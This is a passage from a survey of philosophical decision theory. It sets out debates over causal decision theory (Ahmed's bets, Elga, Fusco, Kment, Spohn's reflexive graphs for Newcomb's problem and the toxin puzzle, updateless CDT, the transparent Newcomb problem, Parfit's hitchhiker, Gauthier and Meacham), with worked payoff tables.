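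According to David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which causal theorists often use, the past would have been almost exactly the same if the agent had acted differently. A small "miracle" (a violation of the actual laws) shortly before the act would have allowed events to go differently. Ahmed devised bets to argue against CDT using this account, and Kment sets out two of them. The first concerns the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together rule out the agent's raising her arm. The agent is certain that determinism is true.

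| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1, so she should keep it down. But P is about yesterday and the laws of nature, which she cannot influence, so CDT gives it the same probability p for both acts. Raising her arm is then worth 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down 11p − 10. CDT therefore recommends raising her arm, the losing bet, because it values that act $9 higher whatever the value of p.

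In the second bet, the agent must either assert or deny L, a deterministic law in which she is highly confident. She wants only to say something true. Suppose L would be true if she asserted it. On Lewis's account, if she denied it instead, the past would be the same and a law would be broken, so L would be false and her denial true. CDT therefore never rates denying L below asserting it, however confident she is in L.

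One could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. CDT would then get both bets right, but Kment describes another bet that this version gets wrong. The payoffs are still those in the table, but the proposition is now that the laws, combined with the state the universe was actually in yesterday, rule out raising her arm. If the laws stay fixed whatever she does, this proposition has the same probability for both acts, so raising her arm again has an expected payoff $9 higher.

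In *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022), Adam Elga generalised the problem. He considers an agent who thinks a deterministic theory D is very probably true and who faces two decisions about raising her hand.

- In the first, she wins a prize for raising it if D is true, or the same prize for keeping it down if D is false. She should surely raise it.
- In the second, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. H is a description of the distant past which, if D is true, guarantees that she raises her hand. This is a form of Newcomb's problem, so a causal theorist keeps her hand down.

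Elga proved that no single way of supposing that she acts can support both choices. P↑ denotes her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P↓ denotes those on the supposition that she keeps it down. If she raises it, D can be true only if H is also true, so P↑(H) is at least P↑(D). If she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false, so P↓(not D) is at least P↓(H). The first choice requires P↑(D) to be greater than P↓(not D). Together, these imply that P↑(H) is greater than P↓(H). But for keeping her hand down to be right in the second decision however small the extra sum, P↓(H) must be at least P↑(H), which contradicts this.

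### Fusco's and Kment's answers

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the agent's beliefs may differ between the two decisions by the time she acts. What she can win affects what she expects to do, which affects what she believes about the past. In Fusco's example, the agent lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. She starts out 75% confident that she will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, she becomes increasingly confident of staying, and stays.

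With the same starting beliefs, she might instead face a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is now $5 better whatever he expected, so she becomes confident of going, and goes. Elga's proof rules out making both of his choices with the same final beliefs, but not from the same starting beliefs.

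If the agent faces both of Elga's decisions at once, Fusco adds their payoffs. In this new problem, keeping her hand down dominates only if the extra $1,000 is more than the prize in the first bet. Fusco also thinks that an agent can decide what to do without settling whether the past or the laws would have been different. This may answer Elga, but it is a weaker reply to Ahmed's bet on the past. In that bet, raising the arm is worth $9 more at every value of p, so a change in p during deliberation cannot reverse the verdict.

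Fusco reports a different reply that Joyce gave to Ahmed in 2016. If D is true, the agent has no real decision to make, because one of her apparent options is impossible. Joyce infers that the agent may leave out the cases in which D is true, even if she thinks D very likely.

Kment instead changes the theory so that the agent holds fixed every fact her decision does not causally affect, including the laws, and evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. In the bet on the past, raising her arm is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, so she values it at −$1. Keeping it down is compatible with them only if P is true, so she values that at $1 and rightly keeps her arm down.

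If she is certain that facts beyond her influence settle what she will do, Kment's rule gives the same values as EDT. If she is certain that those facts leave all her options open, it gives the same values as CDT. In between, the value of an act A is a weighted average of the two:

U(A) = P(settled | A is possible) × EDT value + P(not settled | A is possible) × CDT value.

Whether the agent does A is "settled" if facts beyond her influence determine it, and A is "possible" if it is compatible with those facts. She calculates the EDT value assuming the matter is settled, and the CDT value assuming it is not.

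Under Kment's rule, someone who is certain of determinism should value the options in Newcomb's problem as EDT does and take one box, contrary to the usual causal verdict. Kment accordingly rejects the unrestricted dominance principle. His rule can also favour betting against a law, L, that the agent believes in. Suppose she is 60% confident that L is true and settles that she will deny it, 10% confident that L is true and settles that she will assert it, and 30% confident that L is false and neither act is settled. Asserting L is possible only in the second and third cases, and given that one of them holds, the probability that L is true is one in four. Denying L is possible only in the first and third cases, and given that one of them holds, the probability that L is false is one in three. She should therefore deny L, although she is 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible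 on reflection.

### News from the future

An agent might also learn about the future directly. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of a future event that is caused by the event itself, as when an oracle sees what will happen and reports it. In one of his examples, two presents are under a tree, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent can put a decorative sticker on either present, and an oracle tells her that the one she puts it on will turn out to contain the toy.

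Gallow thinks the agent's temptation to put the sticker on her own present is the same illusion of control as before, because the sticker cannot change what is inside. But the example makes it harder to say what she should hold fixed. Usually she would hold fixed everything in the causal past of her choice, which includes the oracle's report. But here her choice helps to cause the report, and the report may influence her choice, so the choice lies in its own causal past. She cannot hold all of that past fixed while imagining that she chooses differently.

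Gallow proposes that the agent suppose her choice does not depend on its causal past, and then work out what else would change. When her own present holds the toy and her sister's holds the coal, putting the sticker on her sister's present would have put it on the coal. The oracle, who reports what will happen, would then probably have said something else. So the agent does not have to imagine the oracle making a mistake, as she had to with Death, but she still has to treat her choice as if nothing in its past had caused it.

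## Spohn's graphs with the decision as a common cause

In standard causal decision theory, an agent treats her act as if nothing had caused it. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012) has her include her decision in the causal graph as the cause of her act. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976. When people asked why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart, he used to accept the usual answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, but by 2012 it sounded self-pitying to him. He now argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box, and that the usual graphs obscure this by treating the decision and the act as one variable.

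### Acts and decisions

The act node stands for something the agent does with her body, such as picking up one box. The decision node stands for the state of mind that causes the act, which consists of her beliefs, her desires and the intention they lead to. A decision can come hours before the act and can have other effects.

An act and the decision to perform it can also differ in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a flooded road. Driving through the water may be the best act because it is the quickest way home. But deciding to drive through may be bad, because the water may be deep enough to swamp the car before it reaches the other side.

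Spohn starts from a graph of Newcomb's problem without a decision node:

- Act → Payoff
- Prediction → Payoff

In the usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so the agent should take both boxes. If there were such an arrow, everyone would agree that she should take only one. But the arrow seems to stand for an effect that comes before its cause, which the story rules out. Spohn sets out to show that the arrow belongs in the graph anyway, with a different meaning.

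### Eells's graph and the tickle defence

By a principle due to Hans Reichenbach, the correlation between act and prediction must come from a common cause, since neither causes the other. Ellery Eells accepted this in 1982 without claiming to know what the cause was. He reasoned that the agent's decision is the complete cause of her act, so any other factor can affect what she does only by affecting what she decides. His graph is therefore:

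- Unknown factor → Prediction → Payoff
- Unknown factor → Decision → Act → Payoff

In Eells's tickle defence, a smoker's craving screens off her choice from the lesion. In this graph, the agent's decision screens off her act from the prediction in the same way, provided that she knows what she has decided:

P(prediction | decision & act) = P(prediction | decision).

Suppose that, knowing her own state of mind, she thinks box B is full with probability 0.7. That probability is the same whichever act she considers, so taking only box B has an expected value of $700,000 and taking both boxes has an expected value of $701,000. EDT then recommends taking both, as CDT does.

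Critics doubt that agents know themselves so well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections from David Lewis and John Pollock that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them, and that a decision theory should advise these agents too. Paul Horwich adds that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. Her act could then still be evidence about the prediction. Eells had already published a version meant to deal with such doubts, in which the agent learns about herself as she deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that even this version does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

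Spohn accepts Eells's reasoning about this graph. He agrees that the agent should take both boxes if some unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction. But he thinks another graph would explain the correlation equally well.

### The decision as the common cause

In that graph, the common cause is the decision itself:

- Decision → Prediction → Payoff
- Decision → Act → Payoff

The predictor picks up signs of what the agent has decided and fills the box accordingly. The same decision later leads the agent to take one box or two. Every arrow stands for ordinary physical causation and runs forward in time.

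Lewis's formula shows what this does to the verdict. It averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's choice. If the choice is her decision, the following probabilities fit a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

| How box B depends on her decision | Probability | Decide on one box | Decide on both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full whatever she decides | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
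| Empty whatever she decides | 0.01 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full if she decides on one, empty if she decides on both | 0.98 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Deciding on one box is worth $990,000 and deciding on both is worth $11,000. When one applies the formula to the act, the bottom row has probability zero. The contents of box B are causally independent of the agent's act, as the dominance argument requires, but they depend causally on her decision.

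A common cause in the graph is not enough to justify one-boxing. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Wolfgang Schwarz draws the agent's disposition as a cause of both the prediction and the choice, and allows that it may fully determine what she does. He still recommends taking both boxes, because he applies Lewis's formula to the act and treats "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as separate causal hypotheses. Evaluating the upstream variable instead would favour one box, but only if that variable is up to the agent. Spohn thinks it is, because he takes it to be her decision.

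He uses three stories about smoking to separate his view from EDT.

- Smoking causes lung cancer, as it really does. A rational person does not smoke.
- Smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. This is close to the standard smoking lesion and has the form of Eells's graph. Someone with the desire should smoke.
- Smoking is harmless, but the desire to smoke causes lung cancer by some route other than smoking. The desire is then a common cause of smoking and cancer, as the decision is of the act and the prediction in his own graph. He says that a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

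An evidential theorist who does not use the tickle defence would refrain from smoking in all three cases. Spohn refrains only where smoking, or the state of mind that leads to it, causes the harm, so he counts himself a causal decision theorist. He adds that two-boxing cannot define CDT, since Eells, an evidential theorist, also recommended it.

Spohn's example of the harmful desire is less clear than he suggests. People do not usually choose their desires. Someone who already has this one has already suffered any harm it causes, and giving up cigarettes would not undo that. His verdict is easier to accept if the desire is something like a resolution to smoke, which a person might decline to form. But then both the example and his treatment of Newcomb's problem depend on how much control people have over such states of mind.

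### What is left when the decision node is removed

Most decision theorists draw graphs without decision nodes, and Spohn wants to explain how those graphs relate to his. He calls a graph with decision nodes "reflexive", because in it the agent reflects on the causes of her own acts.

Spohn adds such nodes because an agent can predict and explain her own acts, just as she can other people's. She can also plan to let her acts depend on what she learns. If she has lost her glasses, and they are either in the office or in the fridge, the best plan would be to look wherever they are. She can't follow this plan, because she doesn't know where they are. An agent can make her acts depend only on what she knows when she acts, so in Spohn's graphs an act depends directly only on her state of mind.

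A reflexive decision graph is a causal graph in which every act node has exactly one parent, a decision node, and every decision node has at least one act node as a child. A decision node may also have children that are not acts, such as a facial expression or a brain scan. Spohn thinks this is realistic because people often read one another's intentions from faces and gestures, and he says his whole argument depends on it.

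To reduce a causal graph by a variable C is to delete C and repair the gap. All the arrows between the other variables stay. Where there was no arrow from A to B, the reduction adds one in any of these cases:

1. C lay between them: A → C → B.
2. C was a common cause, and A is earlier than B: A ← C → B.
3. A and C had a common effect D, C also caused B, and both A and D are earlier than B: A → D ← C → B. Once D is known, A gives information about C and therefore about B.

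Spohn proved that the reduced graph contains every arrow needed to fit the probabilities of the remaining variables. It contains no unnecessary arrows if the original probabilities had no independencies beyond those the original graph implies. So an arrow in a reduced graph can stand for a common cause that the graph leaves out. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and later brings a storm. In a graph without air pressure, an arrow runs from the barometer to the storm, although barometers do not cause storms.

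After removing the decision node, one "truncates" the graph by deleting every arrow into an act, as an intervention does. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction comes before the act, so the rule for common causes would add the arrow Prediction → Act. Truncation would then delete that arrow, restoring the ordinary graph, on which the agent takes both boxes.

Spohn therefore changes the rule. When the deleted variable is a decision node, the new arrows run from the act to the decision's other effects, even if those effects came first. The result is:

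- Act → Prediction → Payoff
- Act → Payoff

Truncation does not change the reduced graph, because no arrow enters the act. The arrow from act to prediction means only that one decision produced both, though it looks like backward causation. The reduced graph gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as the full graph.

Spohn defends the change by pointing out that the original rule would make the timing of the forecast matter. Suppose the predictor recorded signs of the agent's decision but made the forecast only after she had chosen. The original rule would add an arrow from act to forecast, which would survive truncation, so she should take one box. He thinks both cases should be graphed the same way because their causal structure is the same.

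A two-boxer can agree that timing should not matter and take two boxes in both cases. Truncating the graph before removing the decision node deletes the arrow from decision to act, which leaves no link between act and prediction in either case. Spohn already takes it to be clear in the larger graph that the agent should decide on one box. The formal reduction carries that verdict over to the smaller graph, so it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational.

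The reduction also depends on what the larger graph includes. In the story about the gene, Spohn's method works if the gene is in the graph. Removing the decision node adds an arrow from the gene to smoking, truncation deletes that arrow, and smoking then has no connection with cancer. But if the graph omits the gene, his rule for common causes adds an arrow from the decision to cancer. The graph then has the same structure as the one for the harmful desire, and it implies that the agent should not smoke. Similarly, an arrow from decision to prediction may be there only because the graph omits a common cause of both, such as the one in Eells's graph. An agent who relies on Spohn's graph therefore has to be confident that her decision influences the predictor.

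Following Eells, Spohn requires that the agent be certain, when she decides, which decision situation she is in. Her act would then tell her nothing more about the prediction, which is how the tickle defence led to taking both boxes. Spohn avoids this result by leaving her self-knowledge, and everything that follows from it, out of the probabilities in the reduced graph, because he considers that knowledge irrelevant to which act is best.

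Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, finds this part of the account hard to work with because the first decision node has only one value with nonzero probability, and that value is itself a whole decision model. Barnett also notes that Spohn only sketches the rule that connects decision situations to acts. Spohn admits that he does not know the general rule, but thinks this does not matter for Newcomb's problem, which has a single decision and a single act, so ordinary expected utility is enough once the node has been removed. Barnett shares Spohn's aim and believes the account is equivalent to one in which the agent chooses a whole rule for acting.

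Spohn had already used the same approach in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* to justify cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He defined a kind of equilibrium in which the players' acts may be correlated. In the best of these equilibria for both players, they cooperate. Such correlations seem to conflict with the players' causal independence, and he used reflexive graphs to reconcile the two.

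### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his case is stronger for a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers the agent $10,000 one evening if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A "cerebroscope" reads her intention, and the reward depends only on the reading, so she does not have to drink the toxin to be paid.

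Suppose that avoiding the illness is worth $1,000 to her.

| | Intends by midnight to drink | Does not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | $9,000 | −$1,000 |
| Does not drink | $10,000 | $0 |

By noon the reading has been taken, and whatever it showed, she is $1,000 better off not drinking. She can see this the evening before. Kavka concluded that a rational person could not form the intention to drink, since she would know that she was not going to do it.

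Spohn draws two graphs for the puzzle. In the first, she does not decide until noon:

- Decision at noon → Drinking → Illness
- Cerebroscope reading → Reward

Her decision has no effect on the reading, so she should decide not to drink, and she goes without the $10,000. In the second graph, she decides before midnight, as the scientist asked:

- Decision before midnight → Cerebroscope reading → Reward
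- Decision before midnight → Drinking → Illness

Now deciding to drink is worth $9,000 and deciding not to is worth nothing. She should decide to drink, and at noon she drinks, or tries as hard as she can to.

This argument leaves out the most profitable cell of the table, in which she intends to drink, collects $10,000, and then pours the toxin away. Spohn excludes it because, on his account, someone who has decided also intends to stick to the decision and refuses to reconsider it. If she foresees deciding again at noon, she has not really decided yet. He allows that people change their minds. A woman may sincerely promise to marry and, two weeks later, refuse just as firmly. An observer could say that she decided twice, but if she had expected this when she made the promise, she could not have meant it. His graphs represent the agent's own view, so each act in them results from only one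 decision.

This explains why nobody can win the money by planning to back out. It less clearly gives a reason to drink to someone who decided sincerely but reconsiders at noon. Drinking would then cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. Spohn holds that a person who had really decided will not reconsider. Plans do often work like this, as when people make a plan at night and carry it out the next morning without thinking about it again. But his argument shows that a person who carries out such decisions is better off, and a critic can accept this while denying that carrying them out is always rational.

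### Committed before hearing of the boxes

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent usually learns about the boxes and starts deliberating only after the predictor has filled them. Her decision then comes too late to influence the forecast.

Spohn replies that starting to deliberate late does not mean deciding late. He suggests that the agent was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this commitment to a belief a person has never thought about, such as the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa. Her answer was fixed long before anyone asked the question. In his view, a rational person is committed to one-boxing simply by being rational, and the predictor foresees her choice by observing how consistently rational she is. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part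 of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part.

It is a serious weakness, because it is hard to say what the agent's deliberation does. If it only reveals an earlier commitment, then finding that she is a one-boxer is good news about the box, but she hasn't chosen to be one, just as a smoker doesn't choose her genes. Taking one box to get that news would be the evidential reasoning that Spohn rejects. If her deliberation instead determines the commitment, it affects something that came before the forecast, which would be backward causation, and Spohn rejects that too.

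The comparison with beliefs suggests a middle position, that deliberation could be the exercise of a standing commitment. Similarly, someone who adds up a column of figures for the first time finds out, by doing the sum, what answer she was already disposed to give. Her disposition to calculate correctly explains both her answer and anyone's ability to predict it. But doing the sum today has no effect on yesterday's prediction of her answer. Her earlier ability influenced that prediction, so using Spohn's graph means evaluating that earlier state rather than today's reasoning.

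His argument is therefore strongest as an account of which commitment it is rational to have. It also applies to a philosopher who has been committed to two-boxing for years, because her commitment influenced the predictor too and was, by his standard, a bad one. But someone who had no commitment and makes up her mind only in front of the boxes is like the person who leaves the toxin decision until noon. By his own reasoning about that case, she should take both boxes.

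According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many causal theorists can agree that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, but they hold that one-boxing is still irrational when the time comes. On their view, a two-boxer may have prepared badly, but her act is rational in her circumstances. Spohn does not evaluate the preparation and the act separately, because for him the act only carries out a decision that the agent does not reopen.

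Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, accept Spohn's common cause but find it artificial to place the decision at a single early moment. They treat a decision as a process that begins when the predictor interviews the agent and ends when she takes one box or two. Spohn's decision node becomes the first stage of this process, and the agent may change her mind several times before it ends.

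Viger and colleagues compare the process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the shot. But a golfer who plans to protect an injured shoulder by stopping just after impact will keep hitting bad shots, because the body cannot produce a good first half of the swing without the second. Likewise, an agent who plans to impress the predictor as a one-boxer and then take both boxes will show signs of what she is going to do. They think two-boxing is right for a friend who takes the agent's place at the last minute, because the predictor never interviewed the friend, and the friend's choice has no connection with what is in the box.

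This removes the need for a commitment that predates the interview, but timing is still a problem because the part of the process that influenced the predictor is over by the time the agent stands before the boxes. The golf comparison also depends on the human body being unable to stop cleanly after a good strike. If a golfer could do that, she would be right to spare her shoulder. Viger and colleagues answer that a sudden switch to two boxes would not fit the agent's psychological history, and so would be irrational. A two-boxer could reply that taking an extra $1,000 fits very well with having always wanted as much money as possible.

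They also hold that a one-boxer who won $1,000,000 would have got only $1,000 if she had taken both boxes, because her earlier state of mind would have been different. Causal decision theory excludes this backtracking when it evaluates an act.

Spohn's reasoning also depends on how far back the predictor looked. In Howard Sobel's version of the problem, which Barnett uses, the psychologist may have studied the agent's childhood or know of a gene that determines her choice. If the forecast was based on the gene, her decision did not cause the forecast. The gene is then the unknown factor in Eells's graph, and Spohn's reasoning favours taking two boxes, even if the forecast is just as accurate. Viger and colleagues recommend taking one box even when the prediction was made in the remote past, because the predictor is still responding to a causal chain that ends in the agent's choice. But only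 the last part of that chain consists of her thoughts or intentions, so it is harder to describe the common cause as her decision.

In reply to Spohn, Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model instead of using reflexive graphs. This also leads to one-boxing, and Poellinger considers the result more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story. A non-causal dependence does not require the agent to have decided before the prediction was made. But Spohn could call his argument causal decision theory because every arrow in his full graph is a physical cause, and Poellinger's approach gives that up.

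## Choosing a rule instead of an act

Spohn asks an agent to evaluate the decision behind her act, and Barnett thinks this amounts to choosing a whole rule for acting. Other theorists have her choose the rule directly. A decision rule maps what an agent might observe to what she would do, such as "take only box B if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty". The rule covers situations she may never face, and a predictor who knows it can respond to what she would do in them.

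### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues give the rule its own node in the causal graph. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable V has exactly one extra parent, its mechanism, which sets the probabilities P(V | other parents of V). In the gas grill example, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and its mechanism determines how high it burns at each gas level. A clogged burner would change that mechanism.

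The mechanism of the agent's act is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the graph has two branches:

- Decision rule → Act → Payoff
- Decision rule → Predictor's mechanism → Prediction → Payoff

The rule plays the role that the predisposition played in the earlier graph. The predictor has studied the agent, so the forecast depends on the rule she follows. Every arrow can stand for a physical cause, provided the rule is a feature of the agent, such as a settled way of thinking, that already existed when the predictor studied her.

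Ordinary CDT and its updateless version can both use this graph:

- CDT values an act by E[U | do(act), observations].
- Updateless CDT values a rule by E[U | do(rule)].

CDT's intervention on the act cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the agent still takes both boxes. Intervening on the rule instead changes both the act and the forecast. This gives the same values as intervening on the predisposition: $990,000 for a rule of taking one box and $11,000 for a rule of taking both.

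An experimenter could measure these values by randomly assigning rules to agents, rather than acts as in the test of ordinary CDT. But the experimenter would have to assign the rules before the predictor studied the agents, because otherwise the forecasts could not depend on the rules.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

The theory is called "updateless" because its formula leaves out the agent's observations. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where she sees nothing relevant before she chooses. It matters in a variant with transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. There, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

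Suppose she sees that box B is full. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because she then gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT also recommends this, because she already knows what is in box B and her act gives her no further evidence about it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most common view is also that taking both boxes is rational.

Updateless CDT compares whole rules, and here there are four. The predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

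| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Chance that B is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | 0.01 | $10,010 |

The first figure is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, since an agent who finds box B empty may as well take the $1,000. The third is the same as for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. (A footnote in MacDermott and colleagues' paper calculates it with $1,000,000 in place of $1,001,000, which would give $10,990.)

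Updateless CDT recommends the first rule, so an agent who follows it and sees that box B is full leaves behind $1,000 that she could safely take. She still uses what she sees, because she would have taken both boxes if box B had been empty. But she ranks the rules by the probabilities she had before she looked.

### Why the prediction has to track the rule

The wording of the forecast matters. In some versions of the problem, the predictor fills box B if the forecast is simply that the agent will take one box. An agent who follows the last rule in the table would then make any forecast wrong. If the forecast is one box, she sees a full box and takes both. If the forecast is two boxes, she sees an empty box and takes only that one. These versions therefore cannot include both this agent and a reliable predictor.

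The problem appears as a loop on a graph. The forecast influences the act, because the agent sees its result, but the forecast is also supposed to depend on the act. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the difficulty would remain even without mentioning causes, because the statistical claim that forecasts match acts 99% of the time is false for this agent.

One solution is to exclude such people, as *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) does in a version of the problem that comes from Gibbard and Harper. Meacham also has to deal with agents who take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, since either forecast about them would be correct. He has the predictor leave the box empty for these agents. The best rule in the table above would then earn only $1,000, and an agent would have to take only box B whatever she saw to become rich.

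MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast only how the agent would respond if she saw a full box. That response is part of her rule, which influences the forecast. The forecast determines what she sees, and the rule and the observation together determine her act, so there is no loop. The contrary agent will probably find an empty box and leave with nothing. The forecast about her was still correct, because she would have taken both boxes if she had seen a full one.

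### Why both changes are needed

Unlike in CDT, the agent in updateless CDT chooses a rule instead of an act and doesn't condition on what she sees. Neither change alone is enough in the transparent problem. Let p be her probability, before she looks, that box B is full.

| | Conditioning on a full box | Not conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an act | One box: $1,000,000; both: $1,001,000 | One box: p × $1,000,000; both: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
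| Choosing a rule | One box if full: $1,000,000; always both: $1,001,000 | One box if full: $990,010; always both: $11,000 |

If she selects a rule but takes the full box as given, the comparison leaves out the rule's influence on the forecast. She then gets the $1,000,000 under every rule, so the rule of taking both boxes is worth more. If she ignores what she sees but selects an act, her act has no influence on the forecast, so taking both boxes is again worth $1,000 more. Taking one box is better only in the bottom right cell, where she selects a rule and ignores what she sees.

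MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" for this reason. They add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who conditions on her observations would act differently if she chose a rule instead of an act. For a causal theorist, though, the original Newcomb's problem seems to be one. The agent has no observation to set aside, and intervening on the rule instead of the act is enough to change the recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one.

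Neither change makes updateless CDT cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy, because the agent's rule has no physical effect on the copy's rule.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The transparent-box problem has the same structure as an older problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value the agent's life at $1,000,000.

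Once she is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. The ride is over, and paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. But if she knows in the desert that this is what she will do, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. Counting death as $0, the two rules are worth

- Pay on reaching the city: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- Refuse on reaching the city: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

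Each figure is $1,000 lower than its counterpart in the transparent problem. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Updateless CDT therefore recommends paying.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the first story draws attention to death and the second to the spare $1,000. A hitchhiker who didn't pay would also be cheating someone who had saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. Their conclusion counts against the intuition for two-boxing, but it equally weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for updatelessness, because people who want her to pay may be thinking of what she owes the driver.

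### Gauthier's farmers

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a similar case from David Hume and tries to keep morality out of it. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops ripen first, and his neighbour will help only if she believes he will help her in return. He is a poor liar and she is a good judge of sincerity. He also plans to sell up and retire to Florida after the harvest, so he has no reputation to protect. If at each moment he does what is best for him from then on, he will not return the help. She can foresee this, so both harvest alone.

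Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well the agent's life goes, including both the actions it leads to and those it makes possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating lets him give sincere assurances gets his crops in. An act is then rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even if another act would be better for the agent at the time.

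This is close to choosing a rule, but Gauthier stops short of full updatelessness. In a later version of the story, mutual help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. His neighbour will help only if he promises to return the help in either case. The promise has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so an updateless farmer makes it and keeps it even when he is unlucky.

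Gauthier had once accepted this kind of reasoning. By 1994 he thought that a person who learns that a commitment has turned out badly should not act as if he hadn't learned it. His new test is whether keeping the commitment leaves the agent better off than if he had never made one. The unlucky farmer fails this test, since he would get 0 instead of 5. The hitchhiker passes, because she would probably have died if she had been unable to commit herself.

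The test also rules out acting on most failed threats, though Gauthier partly relaxes it for agents with general policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than without the policy. But no policy can justify carrying out a threat that would be disastrous for the person who made it, even if the threat had seemed very unlikely to fail. Gauthier accepts that a rational agent therefore cannot sincerely make such a threat, even when making it would be her best chance.

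### Dai's and Meacham's versions

Wei Dai dropped this restriction in a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the agent evaluates her options without revising her beliefs in response to what she observes. Dai's updateless decision theory also has her choose the output of an algorithm, which might run in many places. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think its notion of dependence is closer to logical than to physical causation.

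Meacham reached a similar idea through a debate about binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a course of action. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described agents who end up badly off without it. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 on the same scale.

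Taking one more piece never changes whether Eve takes infinitely many, so she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. The case contains no predictor, so the advantage of choosing a whole plan does not depend on being predicted.

Arntzenius and his co-authors took the lesson to be that binding is useful, and denied that such cases count against standard decision theory. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem with extra options, and her success there does not excuse the theory's advice to someone who lacks them. He shows that another theory gives better advice without any binding. It ranks comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face:

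CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w), summed over the possible worlds w.

Here ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that she follows strategy S, and iu(w) is the utility she initially assigns to w. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory. It has an evidential version, which conditions on S, and a causal version, which uses imaging.

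Unlike Gauthier's farmer, this agent need not have made any commitment or plan. Meacham prefers to read "initial probability" as the probabilities the agent ought to have if she had no evidence, since a person's first beliefs in infancy have no special authority.

### From binding oneself to acting as if bound

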